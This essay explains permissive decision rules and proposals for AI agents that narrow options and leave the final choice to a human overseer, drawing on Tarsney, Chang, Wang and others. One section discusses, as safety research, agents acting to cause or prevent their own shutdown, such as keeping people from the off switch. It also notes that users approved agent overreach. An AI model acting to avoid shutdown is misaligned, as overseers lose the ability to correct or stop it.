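# Leaving the choice among permissible options to people: AI agents that narrow the options and hand over the decision

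## What a permissive decision rule leaves open

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions on somebody's behalf, such as booking travel, allocating supplies or answering refund requests. It needs a method for choosing among its options, which decision theory, the field of philosophy and economics that studies choice, calls a decision rule. Many decision rules return one best option, while others eliminate some options and return the rest unranked. An agent whose rule returns several options can stop there and let a person choose. Researchers have worked on versions of this arrangement for medical treatment, donor organ allocation and, more recently, keeping AI systems under human control.

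The principal is the person or body the agent acts for, and the overseer is the person who makes the choice the agent leaves open. If a hospital buys a program that advises on treatment, the hospital is the principal and the treating doctor is the overseer. Someone who uses a travel-booking agent for her own holiday is both.

### Why maximising normally names one option

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* roughly defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. The orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty compares options numerically. It gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the more reason there is to bring that outcome about. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The agent takes the option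 with the highest expected utility.

Suppose an agent directs a rescue and has four plans. Plan A saves 10 people for certain. Plan B has a 50% chance of saving 24 people and otherwise saves nobody. Plan C saves 9 for certain, and plan D has a 50% chance of saving 20 and otherwise saves nobody.

| Plan | Expected lives saved | Chance of saving at least 9 | At least 10 | At least 20 | At least 24 |
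|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If utility is simply the number of lives saved, B has the highest expected utility, 12. Because each plan gets a single number, one plan ranks highest unless there is a tie for the top score. Small changes break such ties. If B saved 20 people when it succeeded instead of 24, it would tie with A at 10, and one more life saved under either plan would break the tie.

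But utility need not rise in proportion to lives saved. If it grows as the square root of the number saved, each further life adds a little less, and A scores about 3.16 against about 2.45 for B. Maximising expected utility still selects one plan, but now it is A. Tarsney (2020) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that the standard axioms of expected utility allow any degree of caution or daring about lives, so long as more lives count as better. Maximising therefore selects one option only after somebody has decided how much risk is worth taking.

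### Stochastic dominance and the permissible set

A much weaker principle doesn't require that decision. Option X stochastically dominates option Y if, for every level of outcome, X is at least as likely as Y to reach it, and for some level X is more likely. In the table, A's chances are at least as high as C's in every column and higher at 10 lives, so A dominates C. B's chances equal D's up to 20 lives and are higher at 24, so B dominates D. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A's chance is higher at 10 lives and B's is higher at 20.

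The definition compares the chances of outcomes, regardless of which events produce them. Tarsney gives the example of two tickets on one coin toss, one paying $1 on heads and the other $2 on tails. The tails ticket dominates, even though its holder will wish they had the other ticket if the coin lands heads. Likewise, B would still dominate D if the two plans depended on opposite sides of one coin.

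Tarsney calls it almost entirely uncontroversial that rational choice requires avoiding dominated options. Most of the dispute concerns special cases, such as outcomes that can't be ranked against one another, which Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* examines. Tarsney goes much further and proposes that an option is permissible if and only if no other available option dominates it. He describes this as "radically revisionary" and knows of one earlier advocate, Charles Manski.

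Dominance, used as the whole rule, is a permissive decision rule, meaning it can allow several options in one situation without ranking them. The options it does not rule out form the permissible set, here A and B. B has the higher expectation, 12 against 10, but that does not rule out A. The two options are not tied, since any improvement to B would break a tie. A remains permissible even if B's successful outcome rises from 24 lives to 30, or to 1,000.

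The rule also gives odd results when the list of options changes. Offered only A and D, an agent using dominance may choose either. If B is added, D becomes impermissible while A stays permissible, so whether the agent may choose D depends on whether anyone thought of B. This violates expansion consistency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists as an axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that two options permissible in a small set be either both permissible or both impermissible in any larger one. An agent that maximises expected lives satisfies it, because A and D tie at 10 and adding B makes both impermissible.

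The two theories are still closely linked. As Tarsney notes, an agent can prefer one option to another without violating the standard axioms exactly when the second does not dominate the first. The agent who counts lives one for one picks B, and the agent with the square-root utility picks A. No agent whose utility rises with every life saved would pick C when A was available, or D when B was. Dominance therefore rules out only options that every such agent would reject, however cautious or bold.

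### Other rules that leave a set

That formulation suggests a more general rule. An agent can score the options by several value functions, each expressing one standard or one person's priorities, and strike out an option when another is at least as good by all of them and better by at least one. Engineers call the remaining options the Pareto front. Suppose the rescue agent scores its plans by expected lives saved and by the chance of saving anyone. A gets 10 and 1, B gets 12 and 0.5, C gets 9 and 1, and D gets 10 and 0.5. A and B again remain, because B is better by the first standard and A by the second.

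Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson built a rule of this kind in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012), for doctors who must weigh outcomes such as a drug's effectiveness and its side effects. They ask clinicians only how large a difference on each outcome would justify a change of treatment. With two treatments, the rule recommends one if it is better by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other. Otherwise it returns both and leaves what they call the "tie-breaking" to the decision maker. They don't ask anyone to state in advance how many units of side effect one unit of effectiveness is worth, because patients will differ on this.

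Another kind of permissive rule uses a single scale and permits every option close enough to the best. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) set a margin, ζ, and require the value of what the rule permits to be at least (1 − ζ) times the best attainable value. Their scale is typically the patient's survival, which is easy to measure but leaves out much else. For example, two doses may keep a patient alive equally well while one has severe side effects. A clinician or patient then chooses among the near-equal options using what the scale omits. Tang and colleagues value a set of permitted actions by its worst member, so the guarantee holds whichever action the person takes. They prefer a proportional margin to a fixed one because a loss that a fairly healthy patient could tolerate might be devastating to a very sick one.

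In the rescue case, a margin of 20 per cent sets the floor at 9.6 expected lives and admits A, B and D, even though B dominates D. A margin of 10 per cent raises the floor to 10.8 and leaves only B. So the tolerance rule can admit plans that dominance rules out and rule out plans that dominance admits, and whoever writes the rule controls the size of the set by choosing the margin. Dominance has no margin to choose, though the set it leaves can shrink once the agent allows for background uncertainty, which is its uncertainty about how good the world will be whatever it does.

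### Three ways to finish the decision

Philosophers distinguish a criterion, which sorts acts into permissible and impermissible, from a decision procedure, which someone can follow to choose an act. A criterion may permit two rescue plans, but an agent in charge of the rescue still has to launch one of them.

The agent could pick arbitrarily, by tossing a coin or taking whichever permissible plan its search reached first. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, considers this entirely appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but often unfitting when the stakes are high. It seems unfitting for the rescue, where an accident of the code would determine whether ten people live for certain or 24 have an even chance of living. The choice could also be arbitrary without being random. An agent that picked the same plan every time would still follow the rule, and an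 observer could not tell its habit from a preference.

Another way is to give the agent a further tie-break. Choosing the permissible plan with the highest expectation selects B, while choosing the one least likely to save nobody selects A. The tie-break then determines the choice, and it can undo the permissiveness altogether. When expectations are finite, an option that dominates another always has the higher expectation, so the option with the highest expectation is never dominated. An agent that screens by dominance and then takes the option with the highest expected number of lives saved will therefore act exactly like one that maximised expected lives from the start. Wang describes self-driving cars, where planning software commonly adds up safety, comfort, progress and energy use with fixed weights and takes the trajectory with the best total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios,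 and Wang writes that nobody claims they express a defensible ethical judgement. In such a system people made the choice earlier, in general terms, and perhaps without noticing.

The remaining way is to hand the decision to the overseer. The choice within the permissible set, when the agent leaves it to a person, is the reserved choice. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The agent draws up the options it could carry out: A, B, C and D.
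2. It applies its decision rule and strikes out C and D. A and B make up the permissible set.
3. It presents a shortlist, the part of the permissible set that the overseer actually sees. With two plans, the shortlist can be the whole set. With several hundred it probably cannot.
4. The overseer picks from the shortlist, and the agent carries out the pick.

Wang's example from transplant medicine comes close to this. Researchers led by Dimitris Bertsimas simulated liver transplants using historical American registry data to test hundreds of policies for how far a donated liver should travel before doctors offer it to a patient. For each policy they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how transplants were distributed among patients by severity of illness. They could then discard every policy that another one beat, and they left the choice among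 the rest to the policy community. People made the reserved choice once, when they picked a rule, and that rule then ranks the candidates for each liver automatically.

An agent that hands over the decision can also use a weaker rule. Only the rule's rejections need to be sound, since a person still judges the remaining options. If the agent instead picked arbitrarily between A and B, the rule would also have to establish that either is good enough to act on.

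### A safety feature or a gap

Some researchers value this openness. An agent that ranks every outcome against every other will usually prefer either to be shut down or to keep running, which gives it a reason to cause or prevent the shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents with no preference between futures that differ in when the shutdown comes. Petersen (2023) develops a choice rule for agents of this general kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under this rule, an option is permissible if it is in the set the rule returns, and mandatory if it is the only member. When futures with different shutdown times are all permissible, the agent has nothing to gain by making one of them more likely. By the same reasoning, an agent with no preference between A and B has no motive to push the overseer towards either.

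Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar position by starting from the human's preferences. In their model, a robot can act at once, defer to a human or do nothing. They prove that deferring is never the robot's best move if the human sometimes errs and the robot is certain what she wants. A person forced to choose between options she cannot compare, they say, may choose differently on different days and so look error-prone to the robot, which weakens its reason to defer. They propose letting her preferences stay incomplete.

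The opposing complaint is that a rule that returns a set of options does not settle which one the agent will choose. In a debate with Petersen, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objected that the agent "somehow picks" one of the permissible plans and then acts as if it had preferred that plan all along. If that plan includes keeping people away from the off switch, it does not help that other plans were also permissible. Petersen agreed that permissibility alone does not make an agent safe to shut down, and pointed to the further conditions in Thornley's proposal. Naming an overseer answers part of Wentworth's objection by specifying who picks and at what step, but the rule may still permit dangerous plans.

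A permissive rule can fail to exclude options that are clearly bad, as in a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with a drug that will relieve it without curing it, or with one of two other drugs. One of those will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. With utilities of 90 for relief, 100 for a cure and −100 for death, the mild drug has an expected utility of 90 and each of the others has 0. Dominance alone permits all three, because each risky drug offers an even chance of a complete cure and the mild one offers none. Tarsney concedes that, without background uncertainty, his rule does not even require saving 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 over saving 10 with probability 0.51. Rules that compare value functions have the same problem. Wang observes that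 preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both sit on a Pareto front. A human overseer would easily settle any of these cases, which is a good argument for having one, but it also means that the rule has left her questions with obvious answers.

People may not choose well among the options left open to them, either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for what an AI agent could do, and for most of those rules they chose to have the agent ask each time. When asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. Approving one proposed action is simpler than choosing between several, so the result applies only partly to permissive rules. But a permissive rule also excludes some options in advance and leaves the rest to the overseer to decide when the list arrives.

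## Ties, missing information, risk attitudes and hard choices

When the rescue agent returns plans A and B, the overseer cannot tell from the list why it includes both. The plans might tie exactly. The agent might lack a fact that would decide between them, or its rule might not specify how much risk to take. The plans might also serve values that there is no settled way to weigh against each other, so that neither plan is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Not all of these situations call for a person's judgement, and an agent that can't tell them apart will bring its overseer questions that a coin toss, a laboratory test or a standing instruction could settle.

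### Ties, missing facts and unsettled risk

If two identical helicopters could fly plan A, and nothing the principal cares about depends on which one goes, the agent can toss a coin. According to *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries* (Sauro, 2017), classical decision theory recognises three responses to a pair of options: choose one, choose the other, or flip a coin. It treats anyone without a preference as indifferent, and so content with the coin. Sauro adds a fourth response for software that acts on a user's behalf, which is to put off the decision and ask the user again. This works only if the agent records "equally good" and "not comparable" separately.

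A tie may also mean that the agent's scores leave something out, as survival rates leave out a drug's side effects. Tossing a coin between the helicopters is safe because their scores omit nothing that matters.

People who lack information can behave as if their options were tied. Sauro imagines a diner choosing between two dishes she knows nothing about. Asked whether she liked them equally, she would say she had no way of knowing, but if she were starving she would flip a coin, just as she would between two dishes she liked equally. The sensible response is to find out what is in them. Likewise, the doctor who can't tell the curing drug from the fatal one needs a test, and nobody has to deliberate about values first. Sometimes the missing fact is the person's own preference, which the agent can learn by asking a short question.

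Missing information often makes no difference to the choice. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), an evaluation of language models, gives the example of a group choosing an apartment without having settled one comparison between its preferences. If the same apartment comes out best whichever way that comparison goes, the agent need not ask. It should ask when each possible answer leaves some acceptable option but no option is acceptable under every answer. A model that asked whenever a preference was missing would do well on the cases that need a question and badly on the rest. Asking is also wrong when no option can meet the request.

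*On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) distinguishes people who can't compare options because they lack information from people who can't because of the options themselves. Someone who lacks information gains by keeping her options open, since she may learn something before she has to choose. Waiting gains nothing if the options will be just as hard to compare later, and for that case the paper models someone who would rather have had fewer options. An agent should therefore delay a decision only if it expects to learn something useful.

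With plans A and B, unlike the diner's dishes, there is nothing left to look up. The agent knows the probabilities, and nobody can find out in time whether B will succeed. The open question is how much certainty is worth to the principal. The agent can ask how many people saved for certain would be as good as an even chance of saving 24. A principal who values each additional life equally would answer 12, which is more than the 10 that A offers, so the agent should launch B. A principal whose utility grows as the square root of lives saved would answer 6, so the agent should launch A.

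One answer settles the choice between A and B, and a few more would let the agent roughly estimate the principal's attitude to risk and apply it to later gambles without asking each time. The principal should be the one to answer. If a rescue service runs the agent, the service's policy on risk should decide, not the personal attitude of the officer on duty. But the principal may have no exact answer. She might say that anything from 8 to 11 seems defensible, and further questions may not narrow the range. At that point the questions are no longer uncovering a preference she already has, and she would have to think the choice through.

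### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a standard way to tell a tie from incommensurability, which Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) illustrates with desserts. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and judges that neither is tastier. She then adds whipped cream to the pie, which makes it tastier. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet. So if she still finds neither tastier, the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty.

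In its general form, the argument has three premises: option X is neither better nor worse than Y, an improved version X+ is better than X, and X+ is not better than Y. X and Y are therefore not equally good, because if they were, X+ would also be better than Y. Versions of the argument go back to the 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, and a well-known one compares careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist.

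To apply the test to the rescue, we can improve A slightly by giving an eleventh person an even chance of rescue. The new plan, A+, raises the expected number of lives saved from 10 to 10.5. It dominates A because it is just as certain to save 10 people and might save 11. It does not dominate B, which still has an even chance of saving 24. The dominance rule therefore leaves both A+ and B open, which shows that it does not treat A and B as tied.

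This result is about the rule and may not hold for the principal. The principal who counts lives one for one preferred B, and the one with the square-root utility preferred A, so for them the first premise is false. For a principal with an attitude between those two, whose utility rises as the number of lives to the power of about 0.79, A and B tie exactly, and the extra half a life breaks the tie in favour of A+. The test shows incommensurability only for the principal whose answers ranged from 8 to 11. Both 10 and 10.5 fall inside her range, so the improvement does not settle her choice. An unsettled attitude to risk can therefore make a choice hard, and the agent can find this out only by asking.

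A few philosophers, known as epistemicists, think that in such cases one option is better or the two are equal, and the person just can't tell which. Chang replies that people have authority over some matters, such as what tastes better to them now, and that if a small improvement might be lost in the margin of error, one can make the improvement larger. Wang argues that Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, would remain torn even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how his mother would fare. Chang and Wang both accept that people facing hard choices usually lack information as well. An agent can check for a hard choice by supplying the missing facts and seeing whether the overseer is still undecided.

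### Parity, incomparability and vagueness

If neither dessert is tastier and they are not equally tasty, philosophers disagree about how they compare. Chang's answer is parity, a fourth relation beside better, worse and equally good. She describes the difference between two options by whether it favours one of them and whether its size is zero. The difference between lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud favours the sorbet. The difference between equally good options is zero and favours neither. The sorbet and the pie are on a par because the difference between them favours neither but is not zero. Incomparable options have no difference in value to describe.

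Chang uses "incommensurable" only for things that no common unit can measure, and one such option can still be plainly better than another. Wang uses the word for any pair in which neither option is better and the two are not equal, which includes both parity and incomparability.

Chang argues that hard cases are comparable, using the example of Mozart's and Michelangelo's creativity. She imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly worse than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She argues that a small step in one respect can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. The argument has critics, and its weak point seems to be the claim about small steps. Similar reasoning leads to the conclusion that nobody is bald, since losing one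 hair never seems to make someone bald.

John Broome and others offer a rival explanation, that hard cases are vague. On their view, the lawyer's career is better than the clarinettist's, worse or equally good, but it is indeterminate which, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Supporters say this theory is simpler because everyone already accepts that words such as "good" have borderline cases. Broome argues further that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but this argument depends on a principle that has many counterexamples, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports.

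The dispute affects only one design question, whether an agent may toss a coin to choose between options. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that when options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, the relation between them always permits an arbitrary choice. When options are on a par, she thinks the relation never permits one, and she argues that people must settle such choices. If she is right, an agent that finds two options open would have to know which of these descriptions fits them before tossing a coin.

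Wang disagrees and would accept a coin toss between Lisbon and Barcelona. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, notes that choosing between a lemon tart and an eclair can fit the same pattern as choosing a career, although only "a rather anxious gourmet" would call the pastries a hard choice. He finds appealing the view that a person may rationally take any option that is not worse than another, but he must then explain why choosing a career is hard at all. The designer of an agent could avoid this dispute by considering the stakes. Whether or not Chang is right, tossing a coin between pastries does little harm, and a decision about who gets rescued should go to a person. The agent would then need a measure of the stakes as well as a test for incommensurability.

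### Several permissible orderings

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) give a more computable account in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. They start from all the rankings of the options that would be fitting to hold, which they call permissible preference orderings. These vary because people can reasonably weigh the relevant criteria differently. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. Two options are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level, and incommensurable if their relative ranking varies between orderings.

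Stochastic dominance is equivalent to this definition of "better" if the permissible orderings include those of every agent whose utility rises with lives saved, however timid or reckless. So, as Tarsney concedes, the rule does not require choosing a chance to save 1,000 lives over a chance to save 10 when the odds are almost the same. It permits the ranking of someone who would give up the extra lives to raise the probability of success by one percentage point. If that ranking were excluded as indefensible, choosing the chance to save 10 would no longer be permissible.

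Permissible orderings can also disagree to a greater or lesser degree. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare Einstein's genius with that of a series of composers, from Bach through Chopin and Schumann to Salieri, and find it steadily easier to favour Einstein as the series goes on. If nearly all permissible orderings place one option above another, they call the first option "almost better" than the second. An agent could tell the overseer, for example, that nine in ten permissible orderings place plan B ahead.

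If the agent also strikes out options that are almost worse than another, it can be left with none, as Hájek and Rabinowicz's own example shows. Suppose the permissible orderings of four options, from best to worst, are 3-2-1-4, 2-1-4-3 and 1-4-3-2. Two of the three orderings place option 2 above option 1, two place 3 above 2, and two place 4 above 3. All three place 1 above 4. An agent that struck out any option ranked below another by two-thirds of the orderings would strike out all four. If it instead replaced 1 with 2, then 2 with 3, then 3 with 4, it would end with an option that every ordering places below the one it started from. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because with more options the majority at each step can be arbitrarily close to unanimous.

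Hájek and Rabinowicz developed the degrees to resist the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim in population ethics that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the degrees a step forward but argue that they avoid that conclusion only with serious drawbacks. An agent that only checks whether permissible orderings agree does not need the degrees.

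### Wang's Identification Problem

In a paper he revised in April 2026, Wang argues that current agents can't tell from their own calculations that a choice is hard. He calls this the Identification Problem. He goes through the methods agents use to handle several objectives, which the table illustrates with invented scores out of ten for the holiday choice. The last three columns add up the two scores using different weights, with the weight on value for money first.

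| Option | Value for money | Architecture | 50/50 | 60/40 | 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Lisbon with a cheaper flight | 8.5 | 5 | 6.75 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Barcelona | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Cheap inland town | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

An agent that uses one weighted sum can report only a preference or a tie. With equal weights, Lisbon and Barcelona tie at 6.5, and a slightly cheaper flight to Lisbon puts it ahead. Changing the weights doesn't remove this limitation.

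A Pareto front keeps both Barcelona and the Lisbon trip with the cheaper flight. It also keeps the inland town because it is the cheapest, although hardly anyone would hesitate to reject it. Wang points out that a shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Both bundles are on the front, since each has more of one fruit and less of the other. So you can't tell from an option's place on the front whether it is worse than, equal to or incommensurable with its neighbours.

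Some engineers might try to detect incommensurability using entropy, a measure of how evenly a system spreads probability over its possible actions. A 50/50 split between two actions has higher entropy than a 10/90 split. Wang objects that an even split can also come from a lack of information or from the options being equally good.

Learning from people's choices is similarly difficult. A record that a traveller picked Lisbon doesn't show whether she preferred it, found the cities incommensurable and picked at random, or began undecided and then reasoned her way to a preference. Benavoli and colleagues model the inconsistency of forced choices by drawing a weight at random for each choice. With the weights in the table, the traveller would book Lisbon when the draw is 60/40 and Barcelona when it is 40/60.

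Wang cares about this mainly because it blocks ordinary ways of aligning AI with human values. He imagines that all ethics experts agree, with certainty, on which values matter, and also agree that no single set of exact weights is correct. They would then judge certain choices hard. An agent with one set of weights would never judge those choices hard, so in that respect it would be misaligned with all the experts.

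### Value functions that must agree

Wang proposes building an agent with several value functions that weigh the same objectives slightly differently. He takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare permissible orderings to the members of a jury. When all the functions rank one option highest, the agent prefers it. When all of them score two options the same, the agent is indifferent. When they rank different options highest, the agent reports a hard choice.

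The 60/40 and 40/60 columns make up the smallest such agent. Lisbon scores 6.8 to Barcelona's 6.2 on the first function, and the scores are reversed on the second, so the agent reports a hard choice. The cheaper flight raises Lisbon to 7.1 and 6.4, but Barcelona still scores higher on the second function, at 6.8. The small improvement doesn't settle the choice, as the test requires for incommensurable options. If Lisbon's value for money rose above 9.5, Lisbon would score higher on both functions and the agent would prefer it. The inland town scores below both cities on both functions, so the agent rules it out, although it was on the Pareto front.

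The result depends on how far apart the weights are. If the functions used 52/48 and 48/52, the cheaper flight alone would make Lisbon score higher on both. Whoever sets the range of weights therefore decides which choices count as hard. Wang wants the range to reflect the trade-offs that are actually permissible, but he doesn't say how designers would find them. His proposal is an untested conceptual sketch, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single function.

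Wang directs his criticism at agents designed as optimisers, and a rule that can permit several options is not a simple optimiser. The dominance rule treated A and B as neither ranked nor tied, and replacing A with A+ made no difference, so a system can represent that relation. But representing it is not the same as recognising a hard choice. A tolerance rule with a margin of 20 per cent on expected lives also permits both A and B, and still permits both options when A+ replaces A, even though its scale ranks B above both A and A+. A permissive rule can therefore pass the small-improvement test merely because its author chose a wide margin.

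Wang's objection to Pareto fronts therefore also applies to permissive rules, which can leave options open for reasons unrelated to incommensurable values. His remedy is itself a permissive rule. Like the rule that produces a Pareto front, it compares options by several value functions, but it admits only weightings that somebody could defend. A designer then has to decide which functions to admit, and whether the system is called an optimiser matters little.

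Like entropy, the proposal can't show whether its functions disagree because several weightings are defensible or because one is correct and the designers don't know which. Wang stresses this difference when he contrasts his proposal with robust optimisation, a family of methods that also varies the weights but assumes that a correct set exists. A common robust method picks the option whose worst score is highest. In the table, that would be Lisbon with the cheaper flight, whose worst score is 6.4 against Barcelona's 6.2. This method wouldn't tell the traveller that the choice was hard, whereas Wang's agent would. But his agent would also report a hard choice if the two weightings were two guesses about what she wants, and then the right response would be to ask her.

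An agent could keep these cases apart if its designers listed unknown facts, attitudes to risk and permissible weightings separately. It could then vary one list at a time:

1. If two options score the same under every combination, it tosses a coin.
2. If some fact would bring the functions into agreement however it turned out, and the agent can get it in time, it makes inquiries. The doctor with the two risky drugs is in this position.
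3. If the functions would agree once the principal settled her attitude to risk, it asks her about that.
4. If they still disagree, it hands the choice to the overseer to deliberate, or tosses a coin when little hangs on the outcome.

Plans A and B pass the second step only because nobody can learn in advance whether B will succeed. If a forecast could settle that before launch, the agent should wait for it. The procedure also depends on the lists being correct. If an agent lists a traveller's unknown taste under permissible weightings, it will ask her to deliberate about something she could have told it at once.

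### Language models

Wang says his argument about optimisers may not apply to language models. A language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona answers by predicting one piece of text after another. In Wang's view, it plays the part of someone deciding and has no holiday of its own to weigh up. He therefore uses self-driving cars and organ allocation as his main examples. He also grants that an advanced model, if asked, will probably say that the choice is hard and describe the advantages of each city. The exception for language models is a large one, since more and more agents run on them.

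He then considers studies that treat language models as decision-makers and examine their choices. Some use methods from economics, which he says assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Others use dilemmas in which principles conflict, but he argues that such conflict doesn't make the options incommensurable. A principle of maximising apples conflicts with one of maximising oranges even when a shopper likes two bundles equally well. He concludes that no study has shown a language model identifying incommensurable options, and that studies of behaviour alone never could, because choices don't reveal whether the chooser lacked a preference, lacked information or was indifferent.

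A model might instead learn to predict which choices people find hard. Wang accepts that this is possible in theory but doubts it would work in practice, because records of choices seldom indicate which ones were hard, few people could label examples reliably, and a small panel of trained experts would not represent everyone else. He adds that predicting how people react to a choice is different from deliberating about it.

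That last difference matters less for an agent that only has to decide when to hand over. It needs to predict when its overseer would find a choice hard, which it can do without finding the choice hard itself. Labelling may also be less of a problem than Wang suggests. A traveller who has never heard of incommensurability can still say whether a slightly cheaper flight would change her mind, and Chang cites evidence that people do make the judgements on which the small-improvement test relies. An agent could ask its overseer such questions directly. If the cheaper flight did not change the traveller's mind, the agent would still have to find out whether she was torn between the cities or knew too little about them.

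## Reasons for giving the remaining choice to a person

Suppose the rescue agent has narrowed the choice to plans A and B and can narrow it no further. No forecast will arrive in time, and the officer in charge has said all she can about how much certainty is worth. A coin toss could settle the choice, so anyone who wants the officer to choose instead has to explain what her choosing adds when nothing known so far favours either plan. Some philosophers answer that a person can create a reason where none existed. Others ask whose attitude to risk the agent should act on, or who will be accountable for the result.

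### Commitment

Chang does not object to machines making decisions for people. In *Human in the Loop!* she calls the attempt to prohibit such machines unfortunate, and points out that banking algorithms have decided for years who qualifies for a mortgage. She makes an exception for options that are on a par, meaning comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

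1. When options are on a par, the reasons that the facts supply, such as costs and benefits, favour neither of them.
2. Since the options are not equally good, the relation between them does not license a coin toss.
3. A person can create a further reason by committing to an option, which means putting her will behind something it offers.
4. A machine cannot do this for her.
5. The machine should therefore recognise hard choices and present them to her.

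Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives the example of someone choosing between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. One career stands for helping others and the other for pursuing truth, and neither value outweighs the other. If she decides she wants to be someone who takes responsibility for others' well-being, she commits to medicine and gains a reason for it that the facts alone did not give her.

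Creating a reason by an act of will resembles making a promise. Laitinen and Sahlgren note in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022) that people who make promises or contracts create new reasons for themselves. They also object that this power isn't limited to options on a par, because people can promise to do things they had good reason not to do. If commitment works like a promise, Chang needs to explain why nobody can make the worse of two options the better one by committing to it.

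Instead of committing to an option, people can drift, which is Chang's word for choosing it without standing behind it. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper, she says that drifting "would be a shame". She compares a machine that settles hard choices to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. Each pick could be a good one, but a child who accepted them all would become the person her parents wanted. So people would lose something even if the machine chose well.

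Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices and should not try. Like Wang, he argues that options on a par don't fit on the single numerical scale that machine learning needs. His main example is software that is supposed to recommend job candidates fairly. One definition of fairness requires men and women to have the same chance of a recommendation. Another requires only that suitable men and suitable women have the same chance. If a larger share of the male applicants is suitable, software that meets the second definition can fail the first. Goodman cites a survey of more than twenty such definitions and a proof that three common conditions are in general incompatible. He infers that rival definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one.

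The incompatibility doesn't prove that much, because two definitions can conflict even when one of them is better for hiring. The employer in the example also commits to a definition only once, before engineers write it into software that scores thousands of candidates without further human input. This supports letting people choose the rule, as the transplant policymakers did, but gives little support to having them decide each case.

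Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots can't commit to an option because they have no will or personal authority, and that designers can't commit on everybody's behalf. Designers could program the rescue agent to launch B whenever A and B are both open, which would settle that choice. But if the slightly better plan A+ turned up instead of A, the instruction wouldn't cover it and the agent would be undecided again. Designers may also lack the authority to commit for others. Nobody can make a committee's decision for it before it meets, and someone who builds a faulty voting machine affects the result without having any right to decide it. Users do have authority over their own choices, but settings they fix in advance won't cover every new case either. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept that a delivery robot could stop and phone its user, though this makes the robot less autonomous.

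An agent might one day commit to an option itself, but it would first have to overcome what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. By his definition, an agent resolves a hard choice only if it starts with no preference and reaches one through deliberation that changes the agent itself. If Sartre's student thought the matter through and joined the Free French, he would have changed himself by doing so. A coin toss or a fixed weighted sum would select an option without any such change. Based on expert opinion rather than proof, Wang takes it as a fact that no existing system can revise its objectives as people do. Some algorithms adjust their own reward models, but only within a learning procedure that people designed for human purposes.

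Wang is unsure whether anyone should build an agent that could resolve hard choices. An agent that could reorder its objectives might adopt goals that its principals reject, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. People may also want to make certain trade-offs themselves, even if machines could make them. Wang's account of resolution doesn't depend on Chang's theory that commitment creates reasons. Someone who doubts that theory can still accept that people may form a new preference through a hard choice and that current machines do not.

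Many hard choices, such as Wang's between Lisbon and Barcelona, seem too minor for these reasons to matter. Laitinen and Sahlgren end by suggesting that a robot might treat every option in a hard choice as good enough and toss a coin, an idea they say only deserves a closer look. Chang objects to a toss only because of how the options relate to each other, which she distinguishes from outside considerations such as saving time. Saving time gives a traveller with forty bookings to make a reason to let her agent toss coins for most of them. Chang can accept this and still say that the traveller misses something, but she misses very little when the choice is about a hotel breakfast.

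Wang adds that people have long let ordinary programs make decisions without expecting them to recognise hard choices. He thinks the problem matters more with AI agents, which are more general and work under less supervision.

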